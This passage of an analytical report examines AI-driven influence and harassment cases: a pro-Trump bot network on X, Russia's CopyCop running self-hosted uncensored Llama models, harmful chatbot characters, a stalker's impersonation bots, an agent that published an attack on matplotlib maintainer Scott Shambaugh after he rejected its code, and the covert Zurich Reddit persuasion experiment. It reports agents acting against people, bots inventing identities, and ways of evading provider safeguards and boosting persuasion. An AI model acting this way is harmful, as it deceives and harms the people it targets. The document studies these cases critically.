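They are right about the cost. A home computer could have written all 130,000 posts in about a week at the speed estimated earlier, more than 20,000 short replies a day. An operator who pays so little for each post can find the campaign worthwhile even if few people read it.

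The total number of views overstates how many voters the political posts reached. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for many views. Some of the viewers could not vote in the relevant election, and some saw only a post about baseball. At the same rate, the 1,200 posts about the Ohio primary would have received between 36,000 and 72,000 views, and the 2,800 about the Arizona primary between 84,000 and 168,000. Both candidates the bots supported lost, though nobody can say how they would have done without that support.

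The argument is stronger for particular threads. A spokesperson for Hamadeh told NBC that the campaign had noticed a flood of critical messages whenever he posted on X. Someone opening one of those threads might have seen mostly hostile replies and concluded that Republicans disliked him. A few dozen views per reply could matter more there than the same number spread across X. But Linvill and Warren did not measure what share of the replies in any thread came from bots, or ask readers what they thought.

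The propaganda researcher Renée DiResta writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." Linvill similarly told Axios in 2024 that AI posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year, and that anyone arguing about politics online was probably still talking to a real person (*AI is already making it easier to spread election lies*).

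Linvill was equally cautious in 2026, when X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had criticised American data centres. He found 59 of those 200, none with any engagement, and called it a "non-story", according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. The 686 accounts got more engagement than that, but the number of accounts doesn't measure influence in either case.

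### The removals and the unknown operator

Linvill and Warren found no sign that X had suspended any of the network's accounts before they published their report on 30 September 2024. NBC then emailed X for comment. X did not reply, but many of the accounts disappeared. According to Collier, X's policies did not explicitly prohibit AI-driven fake accounts. Hamadeh's campaign had not known whom to tell about the hostile replies or how to stop them.

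Hartford told NBC that he was not surprised and repeated his view that a model should reflect its user's values, though people reading the replies could not tell whose values those were.

Nobody has shown who ran the accounts. Linvill and Warren think the number of accounts, their careful design and the technical skill required make it highly unlikely that a lone enthusiast was responsible. They also doubt it was a foreign government. Foreign campaigns usually serve their own country's interests, and it is hard to see what any foreign government would gain from a congressional primary in Arizona. Linvill told NBC that the operator was most likely American.

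There is less reason to rule out a lone enthusiast than a foreign government. In November 2024, the researcher Elise Thomas described another pro-Trump network on X. After finding the first accounts, she confirmed her suspicions by looking for posts in which bots refused a request or admitted to being AI. She argued that software could run such a network almost entirely, so it "could also easily be the work of just one person" (DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024)). The same reasoning applies to the 686 accounts. One computer could have generated the posts, although creating and decorating hundreds of profiles would have taken more work. An operator who copied a prompt from a blog and let the bots sign posts with the model's name also does not look especially skilled.

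The mixture of targets is better evidence that an organisation ran the accounts. An individual Trump supporter would have little reason to oppose Trump's candidate in Ohio, then campaign against a health treaty and return three times to a North Carolina voting law. A consultancy with several clients might do all of this, though neither Clemson nor NBC found a client or a payment.

Larry Norden, an elections specialist at the Brennan Center for Justice, told NBC that if a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on independent campaigning) hired a firm to run such bots, its disclosure forms would not necessarily show it. He also thought an American network of this kind was probably legal, because no law at the time required bots to identify themselves as bots.

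## CopyCop: a Russian network running its own Llama models

Investigators know much more about CopyCop than about the 686 accounts on X. CopyCop, also called Storm-1516, is a Russian network that spreads propaganda through fake news sites. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the security company Recorded Future, concludes that the network very likely runs its own uncensored models instead of using a Western company's. Most of the identities it invents are newspapers, and its models write articles rather than replies to strangers.

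### Dougan, the GRU and 300 websites

John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy, fled to Russia in 2016. Recorded Future thinks he very likely operates CopyCop's sites, with support from a Moscow think tank called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

The U.S. government imposed sanctions on the think tank in December 2024. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, the GRU had helped pay for at least 100 websites, a server to run AI tools, and the rent of the flat where the server stood. The announcement gives no evidence for this and does not name Dougan or any model. Recorded Future connects the server to Dougan partly through Washington Post reporting.

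In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the think tank financed him. In 2022 and 2023, an associate whom earlier media reports place in a GRU sabotage unit regularly sent him proof of payments for the fake sites. This supports the link to the GRU, although the payments were for websites rather than AI. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026) explains that the data is incomplete and that the reporters only spot-checked it, but one person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in it.

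Recorded Future counted at least 200 new CopyCop sites in 2025, besides 94 it had reported before Germany's election that February, and puts the total at over 300. Most of the new sites pose as local news outlets in France or the United States. The total includes many duplicates. Roughly a quarter of the about 140 French sites listed are mirrors, which show the same material at a second address in case the first is taken down.

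### From OpenAI to its own server

CopyCop started with a hosted model. Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) examined twelve of its sites, which had published more than 19,000 articles by March 2024, and found many signs that the operators were using OpenAI's models. They had the model translate articles from outlets such as Fox News, Al Jazeera and the French paper La Croix, or rewrite them with a slant. Most of the sites appeared to post a new article automatically every hour.

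More than 90 articles on one site still contained the operators' instruction to write a conservative version critical of President Macron's government. Leftover text elsewhere listed who to portray favorably, including Trump and Russia, and who to portray unfavorably, including Biden and large corporations.

OpenAI's models evidently did this work, so refusals were probably not the main reason CopyCop stopped using them. Access is a better explanation, since according to the U.S. Treasury, the think tank built its server to avoid foreign web-hosting services that would block its activity. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained instead that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news, because the existing ones had a Western bias.

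OpenAI could have closed the network's account, but it has no control over a server in a rented flat. Other Western companies still had some control over CopyCop. Recorded Future traced 35 sites aimed at Americans to a server address owned by Akamai, an American company that could presumably have taken the sites offline.

The server may not have cost much. Recorded Future suspects that CopyCop uses a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a home computer. At the speed estimated earlier, the model could write up to about 2,000 articles of 400 words a day. Twelve sites that each post once an hour would need only 288.

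### The evidence for an uncensored Llama

The most direct evidence that CopyCop uses a language model is text the model left in published articles. On 19 February 2025, one of the fake American sites ran an article containing a note that the rewrite relied on a "knowledge cutoff of January 2023", the date the model's training data ended. A person is unlikely to write that by hand, but hosted models produce similar notes, so it doesn't show that CopyCop was running the model itself.

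In March 2025, a web address tied to Dougan showed a login page for Open WebUI, a free program that provides a chat window for self-hosted models. The connection to Dougan is fairly strong, because several of his personal projects and some CopyCop sites almost certainly share a server in Russia. The page is weaker evidence about the model, because Open WebUI can also connect to models hosted elsewhere. An outsider can't tell from a login page which model is in use or whether CopyCop's articles were written with it.

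Television footage of Dougan's June 2025 interview with French media provides firmer evidence. It shows a script with a function for restarting Ollama, software that runs models locally. Someone who used only a hosted model would have no reason to write such a function. Recorded Future does not report a model name from the footage.

Dougan also said in an interview that month that he ran his own models instead of using commercial ones. At the Moscow round table, he had said he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to fine-tune Western models on, and had mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama. Recorded Future does not say whether TASS agreed or whether he ever fine-tuned the models. If he didn't, the slant in CopyCop's articles probably came from instructions to the model, as it had in 2024.

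Of these four pieces of evidence, only Dougan's statements indicate that the model was uncensored, and he is not a reliable witness. In 2024 he denied that his sites were part of a Russian operation. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) reports that he also claimed to be Guccifer 2.0, the supposed hacker who leaked Democratic Party documents in 2016. His account is still believable, because the script supports part of it and the Washington Post had separately reported that the network used an uncensored Llama 3 model.

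Recorded Future words its conclusions more cautiously as they become more specific:

| Conclusion | Recorded Future's wording | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the articles | Almost certainly | Leftover text in articles |
| CopyCop runs its own uncensored model | Very likely | Login page, script, Dougan's statements |
| It is a version of Llama 3 | Likely | Dougan's mention of Llama, the cutoff date, the Washington Post |
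| It is one of two particular versions | "Likely" in some places, "potentially" in another | Popularity of those versions |

To reach the last conclusion, Recorded Future looked for a Llama model whose training data ended around January 2023. The closest match had 8 billion parameters and a cutoff of March 2023. Recorded Future then named its two most popular uncensored versions, Dolphin 2.9 and Lexi.

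This guess is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The January date comes from the model's own output, and models often get such dates wrong. Both candidates are popular, which makes them good first guesses, but CopyCop could have chosen from thousands of other models or altered one itself. The report is also inconsistent about whether the original model was Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, though the names of both candidates suggest Llama 3. None of the leftover text quoted in the report mentions Dolphin, whereas the bots on X revealed that name repeatedly.

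### Published mistakes

CopyCop's software apparently prompted the model to return each article as JSON, a format that labels the parts of a text so that another program can separate the headline from the body. The model's output did not always follow this format. Recorded Future quotes one published passage containing a generated message that the input text was unclear, with a request for more context. In June 2025, a site called Silver City News ended an "exclusive" about a planned Russian attack on Ukraine with a note describing the rewrite as objective and factual.

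Recorded Future thinks such errors probably result from using local, uncensored models, because removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions. That is plausible, but Recorded Future did not test an altered Llama against an unaltered one, or compare error rates before and after CopyCop left OpenAI. Instructions were already leaking into articles before the switch. The Macron instruction appeared in 90 of the 19,000 articles published by March 2024, or about 0.5%, and there were other leaks in that period. A model with 8 billion parameters might also struggle with JSON because it is small. With either model, readers saw the mistakes because nobody had checked the articles first.

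If the alteration did make the model less reliable, CopyCop may have gained little in return. OpenAI's models had already written slanted articles for it, and it could have run an ordinary Llama on the same server.

### How the stories reached people

Most of the rewritten articles probably had few readers. By the time Recorded Future published its report, only six of the 35 sites aimed at Americans had carried one of CopyCop's own false stories or been mentioned on social media. The other 29 had published only rewritten news. Such articles make a site look like a working newspaper, so that the network can later use it to plant a false story.

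People devised the planted stories. Recorded Future believes the think tank prepared most of them and Dougan some. The stories relied on forged documents, staged interviews with supposed whistleblowers, and deepfakes (videos faked or altered with AI). In April 2025, for example, one of the sites posted a video of an anonymous "cartel member" claiming that Ukraine was selling American weapons to Mexican gangs. The suspected Llama models produce only text, so any AI used in the videos was a different tool.

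Social media influencers then spread the stories. In April 2024, a fake London newspaper reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought Highgrove House, a former home of King Charles, for £20 million. Several prominent accounts shared it, and one post had over 250,000 views within 24 hours. At 30 to 60 views per reply, the network of 686 accounts would have needed roughly 4,000 to 8,000 replies to get that many views. In 2025, two influencers shared articles about Moldova within 20 minutes of each other, using identical wording, which suggests somebody had given them a script.

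The model contributed to some planted stories, including the Silver City News "exclusive", which two other Russian networks passed on. Even so, having a prominent account share a false story mattered far more than having an uncensored model write it.

The Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, grades influence operations from 1, when posts stay within one community on one platform, to 6, when they provoke a policy response or a call for violence. Recorded Future says CopyCop's stories routinely reach 3 (several platforms) and 4 (mainstream media), and have reached 5 (repeated by celebrities or politicians). The company does not say what share of the stories get that far. The scale measures only how widely a story spreads, so a high grade doesn't mean many people believed it.

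Articles that people don't read may still reach chatbots, which search the web and are trained on text from it. A claim repeated on hundreds of sites can then appear well supported. Dougan described this as a goal in January 2025. According to *Dougan-Leak* (Wannenmacher, 2026), the files from the 2026 hack also contain his plans for pro-Russian content and AI. Recorded Future warns about the risk but does not measure how often chatbots have repeated CopyCop's claims.

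### Activity in 2026

The European Union sanctioned Dougan on 15 December 2025 (Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV*, 2026), but the network continued. Hock reports that it tried to stir up feeling before the 2026 state elections in Saxony-Anhalt and Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania. It also invented claims against three Democratic Senate candidates before the American midterms, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026). In *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms*, Bond (2026) quotes researchers who saw Kremlin-backed groups more broadly returning to tactics from earlier elections.

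According to Lyndell, Dougan was by then broke and largely forgotten, complaining about Russian internet censorship and threatening to move to Belarus. Recorded Future attributes only part of the network's activity to him, so the 2026 stories may not have involved his server. The hacked data includes a simulation of the program he wrote to spread articles in bulk with AI, which may help researchers establish which model he used.

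## Persona bots turned on individuals

CopyCop and the network of 686 accounts on X tried to sway large numbers of voters. Other persona bots harm one person at a time. That person may be the bot's own user, somebody it impersonates or somebody it writes about. Harm to users has been common enough on chatbot websites that analysts have surveyed it. The best-documented case of impersonation is a stalking prosecution in Massachusetts, and the best-documented case of a bot writing about somebody is an AI agent's attack on a volunteer programmer. The model is unknown in both cases, and there is no sign that anybody needed an uncensored one.

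### Characters that encourage self-harm

Character chatbot sites let people create a character by writing a description, then publish it for others to talk to. The description, often stored in a file called a character card, works as a system prompt. Graphika's analysts ran keyword searches on five of the most popular sites (Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI) for *Character Flaws*, a 2025 report on harmful characters. They recorded characters that were live on 31 January 2025, and also studied discussions on Reddit, 4chan and Discord where people swap advice on making characters.

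The searches found more than 10,000 chatbots labelled as sexualised minors, nearly all of them on Chub AI.

Graphika gives no total for characters that encourage eating disorders or self-harm, so it is unclear how common they were. Some act as friends who share the habit. When an analyst claimed to be fasting, one character cheerfully claimed to be fasting too. Others act as harsh coaches who insult users to make them eat less. One insulting character on Character.AI had over 15,000 chats, though that is not a count of users.

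People with eating disorders often say they join online communities to feel less alone, and Graphika thinks the characters probably meet the same need. The friendly characters may therefore be as worrying as the insulting ones, and a toxicity classifier would be less likely to catch them. Graphika did not measure whether either type made anyone's illness worse.

The analysts also easily got general-purpose chatbots based on leading companies' models to act as abusive coaches. So, at least in early 2025, a person who wanted such a coach didn't need an uncensored model or a special website.

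### Why extremist characters were rare

Each of the five sites had at most 50 characters that fit Graphika's category of hateful or violent extremism, out of tens or hundreds of thousands, for a total of at most 250. They included six versions of Adolf Hitler and nearly a dozen of Luigi Mangione, the man accused of shooting the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare.

Graphika's explanation is that other harmful characters come from communities. Eating-disorder groups and serial-killer fan groups existed online long before chatbots, and their members now make characters for each other. People interested in erotic role-play have formed new groups, which rank models and hold weekly competitions. By contrast, characters that simply repeat extremist views seem to come from individuals working alone. Even most of the mass-shooter characters appeared to be made for erotic role-play, with the killings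 as a backstory.

The true number is probably higher, because the analysts searched for only a sample of keywords and some makers had disguised the names of the people they depicted. The low count is also weak evidence about social platforms. Visitors to a chatbot site choose which character to talk to, so someone who wants to abuse strangers has no reason to publish a bot there.

### Hosted and open models on chatbot sites

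Character.AI and similar sites provide hosted models, although the company behind a site may be using an open-weight one. Graphika does not report how many characters ran on each kind. Most of the discussion it saw about eating-disorder characters concerned Character.AI, so the clearest examples of harm to users come from a hosted service.

Chub AI is mainly a place to share character cards, and users have more choice of model. Some cards recommended OpenAI's GPT-4, and at least one also listed Mixtral, an open-weight model. Users could connect the site to hosted models with their own accounts, or download many of the cards and run them with a local model. Because a card is only text, it works with both hosted and local models, and deleting it from Chub AI does not affect downloaded copies.

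The resale of account credentials also makes account bans less effective. Graphika found eight services on 4chan that gave people access to companies' hosted models, in a market where users resell one another's credentials. A provider that closes a misused account may punish a customer whose credentials somebody resold, while the person who misused it moves to another account.

Stricter moderation may also push users to sites with fewer restrictions. Character.AI reportedly tightened its controls after a minor who used it heavily died by suicide. Recommendations of less restricted sites were one of the five main themes in the Reddit posts Graphika collected, although Graphika did not establish how many people moved.

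### The chatbots that impersonated a stalking victim

From 2008 until federal agents searched his home in September 2024, James Florence Jr., who had worked at software companies, harassed women he knew. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), he admitted making at least three chatbots modeled on one of the women, on two platforms, between about September 2023 and July 2024. He pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. In July 2025, a federal court in Boston sentenced him to nine years in prison and ten years of supervised release, according to *Plymouth man sentenced after cyberstalking over a dozen Mass woman for years* (2025).

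Florence gave the chatbots the woman's name, image, and personal and professional details. Users of a chatbot platform presumably knew they were talking to software, but if one asked where she lived, a chatbot could reply with her real home address and ask, "Why don't you come over?" A model is unlikely to have learned a private person's address in training, so the dangerous part of that answer came from the information Florence supplied.

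The chatbots were a small part of what Florence did to her. He used at least 30 accounts to harass or impersonate her and put her details on at least 15 websites. By February 2023, months before he made the first chatbot, he had posted altered images that led strangers to send her threats. In late 2017 he had placed an advertisement, written as if by her, in a casual sex section of Craigslist. The chatbots served much the same purpose as the advertisement, but they could also answer questions from any number of people without his attention.

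It is unclear how much harm the chatbots added. By August 2024 the woman had received dozens of distressing texts, emails and calls from strangers. The statement does not link any of them to a chatbot, and her details were on many other sites by then.

The statement's account of the chatbots does not name the platforms or models, but it does mention one hosted chatbot, Snapchat's My AI. Screenshots showed that the version in Florence's account looked strikingly like the woman, but he is not alleged to have used it to contact anyone.

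An ordinary model could also have written the reply with the address. A character in a harmless story might give an address and invite someone over, and a model cannot detect that a real woman lives there. An ordinary model might have refused sexual conversations, but some chatbot sites allow those anyway.

The platforms offered better opportunities to intervene than the model did. They could have checked new characters for street addresses, removed the chatbots after a complaint or closed Florence's accounts, and their records could have helped investigators identify him. If he had used a local model, he would not have had to worry about a model provider, but he would still have needed a public website to reach strangers, and its owner could have removed the bot.

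Such powers help only if companies use them. Twitter refused to take down an account that Florence had made in another victim's name, and the account was still public in February 2025. The court eventually held the user responsible, as Hartford thinks it should, but by then Florence had been harassing women for 16 years.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. An agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as submitting code, without asking a human at every step. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of bias and "gatekeeping". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) dates the incident to 11 February and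 notes that Shambaugh disputed some of the claims.

The agent used the name MJ Rathbun. A page on its website, *About MJ Rathbun*, presented it as a scientific programmer with "profound expertise" in several programming languages. The agent did not hide that it was an AI.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and published the file that defined its personality. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) reproduces the file. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and encouraged it to hold strong opinions, support free speech and stand firm if humans or other AIs tried to intimidate it. The file did not mention retaliation. The only firm rule was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information.

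The operator may not have written all of the agent's personality file. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, lets agents edit their own personality files, and the operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote some of the lines, partly because they contain spelling mistakes, and that the agent added others.

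### What the operator did

By the operator's account, the agent's main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator also told it to blog often about its work and to answer comments without asking first. Most of the operator's later messages were five to ten words long. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that people were criticising it, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for at least six days after the attack.

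These arrangements probably mattered more than the boastful personality. Because the bot had been told to blog about its work, a public post was a normal response to a rejected change. If the operator had insisted on approving each post, a bot with the same personality would have produced only an angry draft.

Theahura, a blogger whom Shambaugh quotes, called the configuration "very tame" but thought the lines about being a god and championing free speech might have caused the agent's behavior. That is a reasonable guess, and models imitating X users in experiments have produced insults without being asked to. But Shambaugh reports no test of the agent with those lines removed.

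He also considered whether the operator was telling the truth, and gave odds on three explanations:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | Speed, writing style, activity day and night, and a later apology from the agent |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | An anonymous operator, no private logs, and six days of silence |
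| A human pretended to be an AI agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind, and humans known to pose as bots elsewhere |

Some of the evidence for the first explanation is weaker than it looks. The agent was active for 59 hours without a break and published the attack about 8 hours in, which is good evidence that software did the work, but the operator could have sent it a short message at any point. The agent had also posted a nearly complete copy of its personality file, which matched the operator's copy. Both appeared on a blog the operator could edit, so the match does not independently confirm the file.

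Shambaugh argues that whether the bot was told to attack him matters little to victims, because a tool that attacks people on request is as dangerous as one that does so unprompted. The damage to him is the same in either case, but the remedy is very different. Better supervision would prevent an accidental attack but would not stop an operator who wanted one.

### An unknown model

The operator switched between several models from several providers, and neither Shambaugh nor the AI Incident Database identifies them. Some were presumably hosted by the companies that made them. But some providers also host uncensored models, so one of these could have generated the post.

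According to Shambaugh, ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked on their websites. He gives no test results, and the agent may never have received such a request. If the operator's account is accurate, it had only a general instruction to respond to comments and write about its work. Shambaugh found no sign in the personality file of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. Ordinary local models wrote aggressive partisan replies for Olejnik without refusing once, and an indignant post about a rejected code change seems no harder to get.

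The post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh informally estimated that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident that contained AI-generated quotations falsely attributed to him. It later retracted the article.

In a later post, Shambaugh wrote that his response had worked "for now". He had recognised the author as an AI agent, so he did not fear a violent stalker. He also had the time and knowledge to draft his own account the same day, while many other people would have had neither.

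### What the providers could have done

An output filter might have caught the attack on Shambaugh, but it would have had to tell defamation from ordinary criticism without knowing the facts of the dispute. Rate limits would not have stopped a single post. Logs would have been more useful, because they could show whether the operator had asked for the attack. Because the operator switched between providers, no single company had the full record, and Shambaugh did not know which one to complain to.

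With a local model, there would have been no provider's filter and no outside record of the prompts. But whichever model the agent used, GitHub could have suspended its account and the operator could have switched the agent off. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut it down, and asked GitHub to keep the account online as a public record. The agent had stopped posting by the time he published the operator's version of events.

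Shambaugh calls the agent untraceable, which is probably too strong. The model providers and GitHub may have had records that could identify the operator, though Shambaugh could not see them.

He also warns that one person with a hundred agents could attack thousands of people, though this is a forecast. Florence used more than 60 accounts on nearly 30 platforms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. An agent that can research a person, write a post and publish it could do part of that work without supervision.

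Shambaugh wants rules that make AI agents identifiable, hold their operators liable, and require platforms to enforce both. Such rules could work even for local models if they applied to agents' accounts, because an agent needs an account to post on a platform, no matter where its model runs.

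## The Reddit experiment and whether invented personas persuade

Nobody measured whether the accounts on X or CopyCop's articles changed anyone's mind. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure how often AI comments did so on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum whose old threads Olejnik used. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their accounts argued with users who didn't know that AI had written the comments. By the team's count, the most successful version changed people's views more than six times as often as human commenters did. But the team never tested whether the bots' invented identities contributed to that result.

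### How the bots worked

On r/changemyview, a poster who reconsiders an opinion because of a reply can give its writer a public award called a delta.

According to the team's draft results, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the software skipped any post that required knowledge of events after 2023 and assigned the rest at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment.

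The software generated 16 candidate replies to each post, and an AI judge picked one in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment, but the review could happen shortly after publication under the research plan, which the political scientist Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*. The team planned to delete any comment that mentioned it was AI-generated. Such mentions had given away many of the accounts on X.

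The experiment used 34 accounts. The team disclosed 13 of them, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, and Reddit removed the other 21, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*. Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the archive's 1,532 comments, which came from 33 accounts and had a median length of 226 words.

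The generic and personalised replies came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and the community-aligned ones from a fine-tuned GPT-4o. Llama was the only open-weight model, and it is far too big for a home computer because its weights take up about 200 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. Nothing suggests that the team used an uncensored version. The archive doesn't identify the model behind each comment, so it is unknown how many came from Llama. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that OpenAI's rules require customers to tell people when they are dealing with an automated system, but the team used GPT-4o without doing so.

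### The delta rates

The draft gives the share of comments that earned a delta:

| Comments | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The human figure covers comments that replied directly to a post. A comment counted as a success if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it. This is a generous count, so it doesn't explain the low rate. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, found a similar rate of 2.3% in its sample of comments from the forum.

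The bots answered 1,061 posts, but the team discarded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. Munger objects that people may have been more likely to delete posts where the bots had failed to persuade them, and that this could account for the whole gap between the AI and human rates.

It could account for a lot, but probably not all. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the 478 comments earned roughly 70 deltas. Even if none of the discarded comments earned one, the rate over all 1,061 posts would be

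70 / 1,061 = 6.6%

which is still more than twice the human rate.

Munger also objects that the comparison ignores effort. Few people would draft 16 replies to a stranger and post only the best. The draft paper ranks the personalised bots above 98% of the forum's experts, meaning frequent commenters who had already earned at least 30 deltas. Munger calls such rankings meaningless, and they don't show that a model argues better than a person who puts in equal effort. But the operator of a real bot network could also generate 16 drafts with almost no effort, so it is fair to include that advantage when judging the danger.

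A delta is also a crude measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion on the forum, points out that the poster alone decides whether to give one, and that it is all or nothing, so it misses small changes of mind. A delta can also overstate how much a poster's view changed. In an exchange reproduced in the Zurich draft, a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects gave a delta to somebody who proposed raising all teachers' pay. The poster agreed that all teachers should earn more but did not withdraw the original idea. Some deltas may be little more than a polite acknowledgement of a good point, and the draft reports no follow-up to check whether the new opinions lasted.

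Outsiders can't settle these questions by reanalysing the archive, because it doesn't record which condition each comment belonged to. The researchers decided not to publish their results, and Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they permanently stopped using the data.

### The invented identities

The bots invented experiences that suited the argument. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one bot that posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another that wrote "as a Black man" and criticised Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

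Jaidka and Ahmed had a Llama model label the archived comments and found that 42.9% included a first-person claim to some identity. Many of these were presumably less dramatic than the ones in the news; one comment mentioned working in tech. About 65% of the comments appealed to personal experience, and 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research. Earlier work on the forum found that most human counter-arguments contain no claim to authority of any kind.

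The experiment can't show whether the false identities helped, because the team did not make them one of the conditions. The generic and personalised versions differed in what information the models were given about the poster, not in who the bot claimed to be. To measure the effect of a persona, the team would have had to post similar arguments with and without one. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the deltas earned by the two kinds of comment either.

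Munger thinks that false personal stories, tailored to the question, could obviously be more effective than the truth. That is plausible, since it is awkward to dispute a stranger's account of their own assault. But the bots also replied quickly, wrote at length and posted only the best of 16 drafts, and any of these could have earned them deltas. (The team did check that its results held up after allowing for speed.)

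### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had finished, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. In a defence quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments. But they argued that the forum's users ask for arguments against their own views, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

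Users had asked for counter-arguments, but the forum's rules banned AI comments. Someone who posted about sexual violence against men received the reply from the invented survivor. The team couldn't have tested covert persuasion if the bot had identified itself, but they could have asked the moderators for permission. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, which didn't require experimenting on anyone without consent.

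Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University thought it had harmed the forum, because people who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking part. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company would make formal legal demands of the team and the university.

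The university first told the moderators that the project had produced important insights and posed minimal risks. It then said in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* that its ethics committee had found the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee had given the team non-binding advice to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. According to the moderators, quoted by Search Engine Journal, the team also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had approved to personalised ones without consulting it again. The instructions to the model that profiled users falsely stated that those users had consented. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

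### Training a small model to persuade

Controlled experiments avoid many of these problems, since participants agree to take part and researchers can ask for their opinions before and after. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest. In three studies, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with a language model that tried to move them towards a chosen position. They rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100. The effect is the difference between their average rating afterwards and the average in a control group that had no such conversation.

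The most important result for local models came from the small Llama 3.1 8B. After the researchers trained it for ordinary conversation, it moved opinions by about 6 points. They then trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, Llama generated at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the effect to about 9 points, which matched or exceeded the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

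Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could use such methods to build highly persuasive models and bypass the safeguards on hosted ones. That is possible, but in their own setup a hosted model selected every reply. This reward model was a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. An operator avoiding OpenAI would have to train another reward model, which would require thousands of conversations with people whose opinions had been measured before and after.

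Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had almost no effect (0.26 points, which could be chance). The Zurich team's model trained on successful comments did worse than the models without such training. Choosing between many drafts appears to work better than copying past successes, although the Zurich conditions also used different mixtures of models.

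These gains came with lower accuracy. Across the small and large Llama models, the reward model increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A prompt instructing models to rely on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight tested, but it lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told the large Llama model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Models that made more claims of any kind tended to be more persuasive, and those that made the most claims also tended to get more of them wrong.

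Refusals may matter more when a model is asked to promote a plainly false claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), several hosted models argued for conspiracy theories and substantially increased belief in them, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused. An operator whose hosted model refused would have a reason to use an uncensored one.

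### Personal details and false statistics

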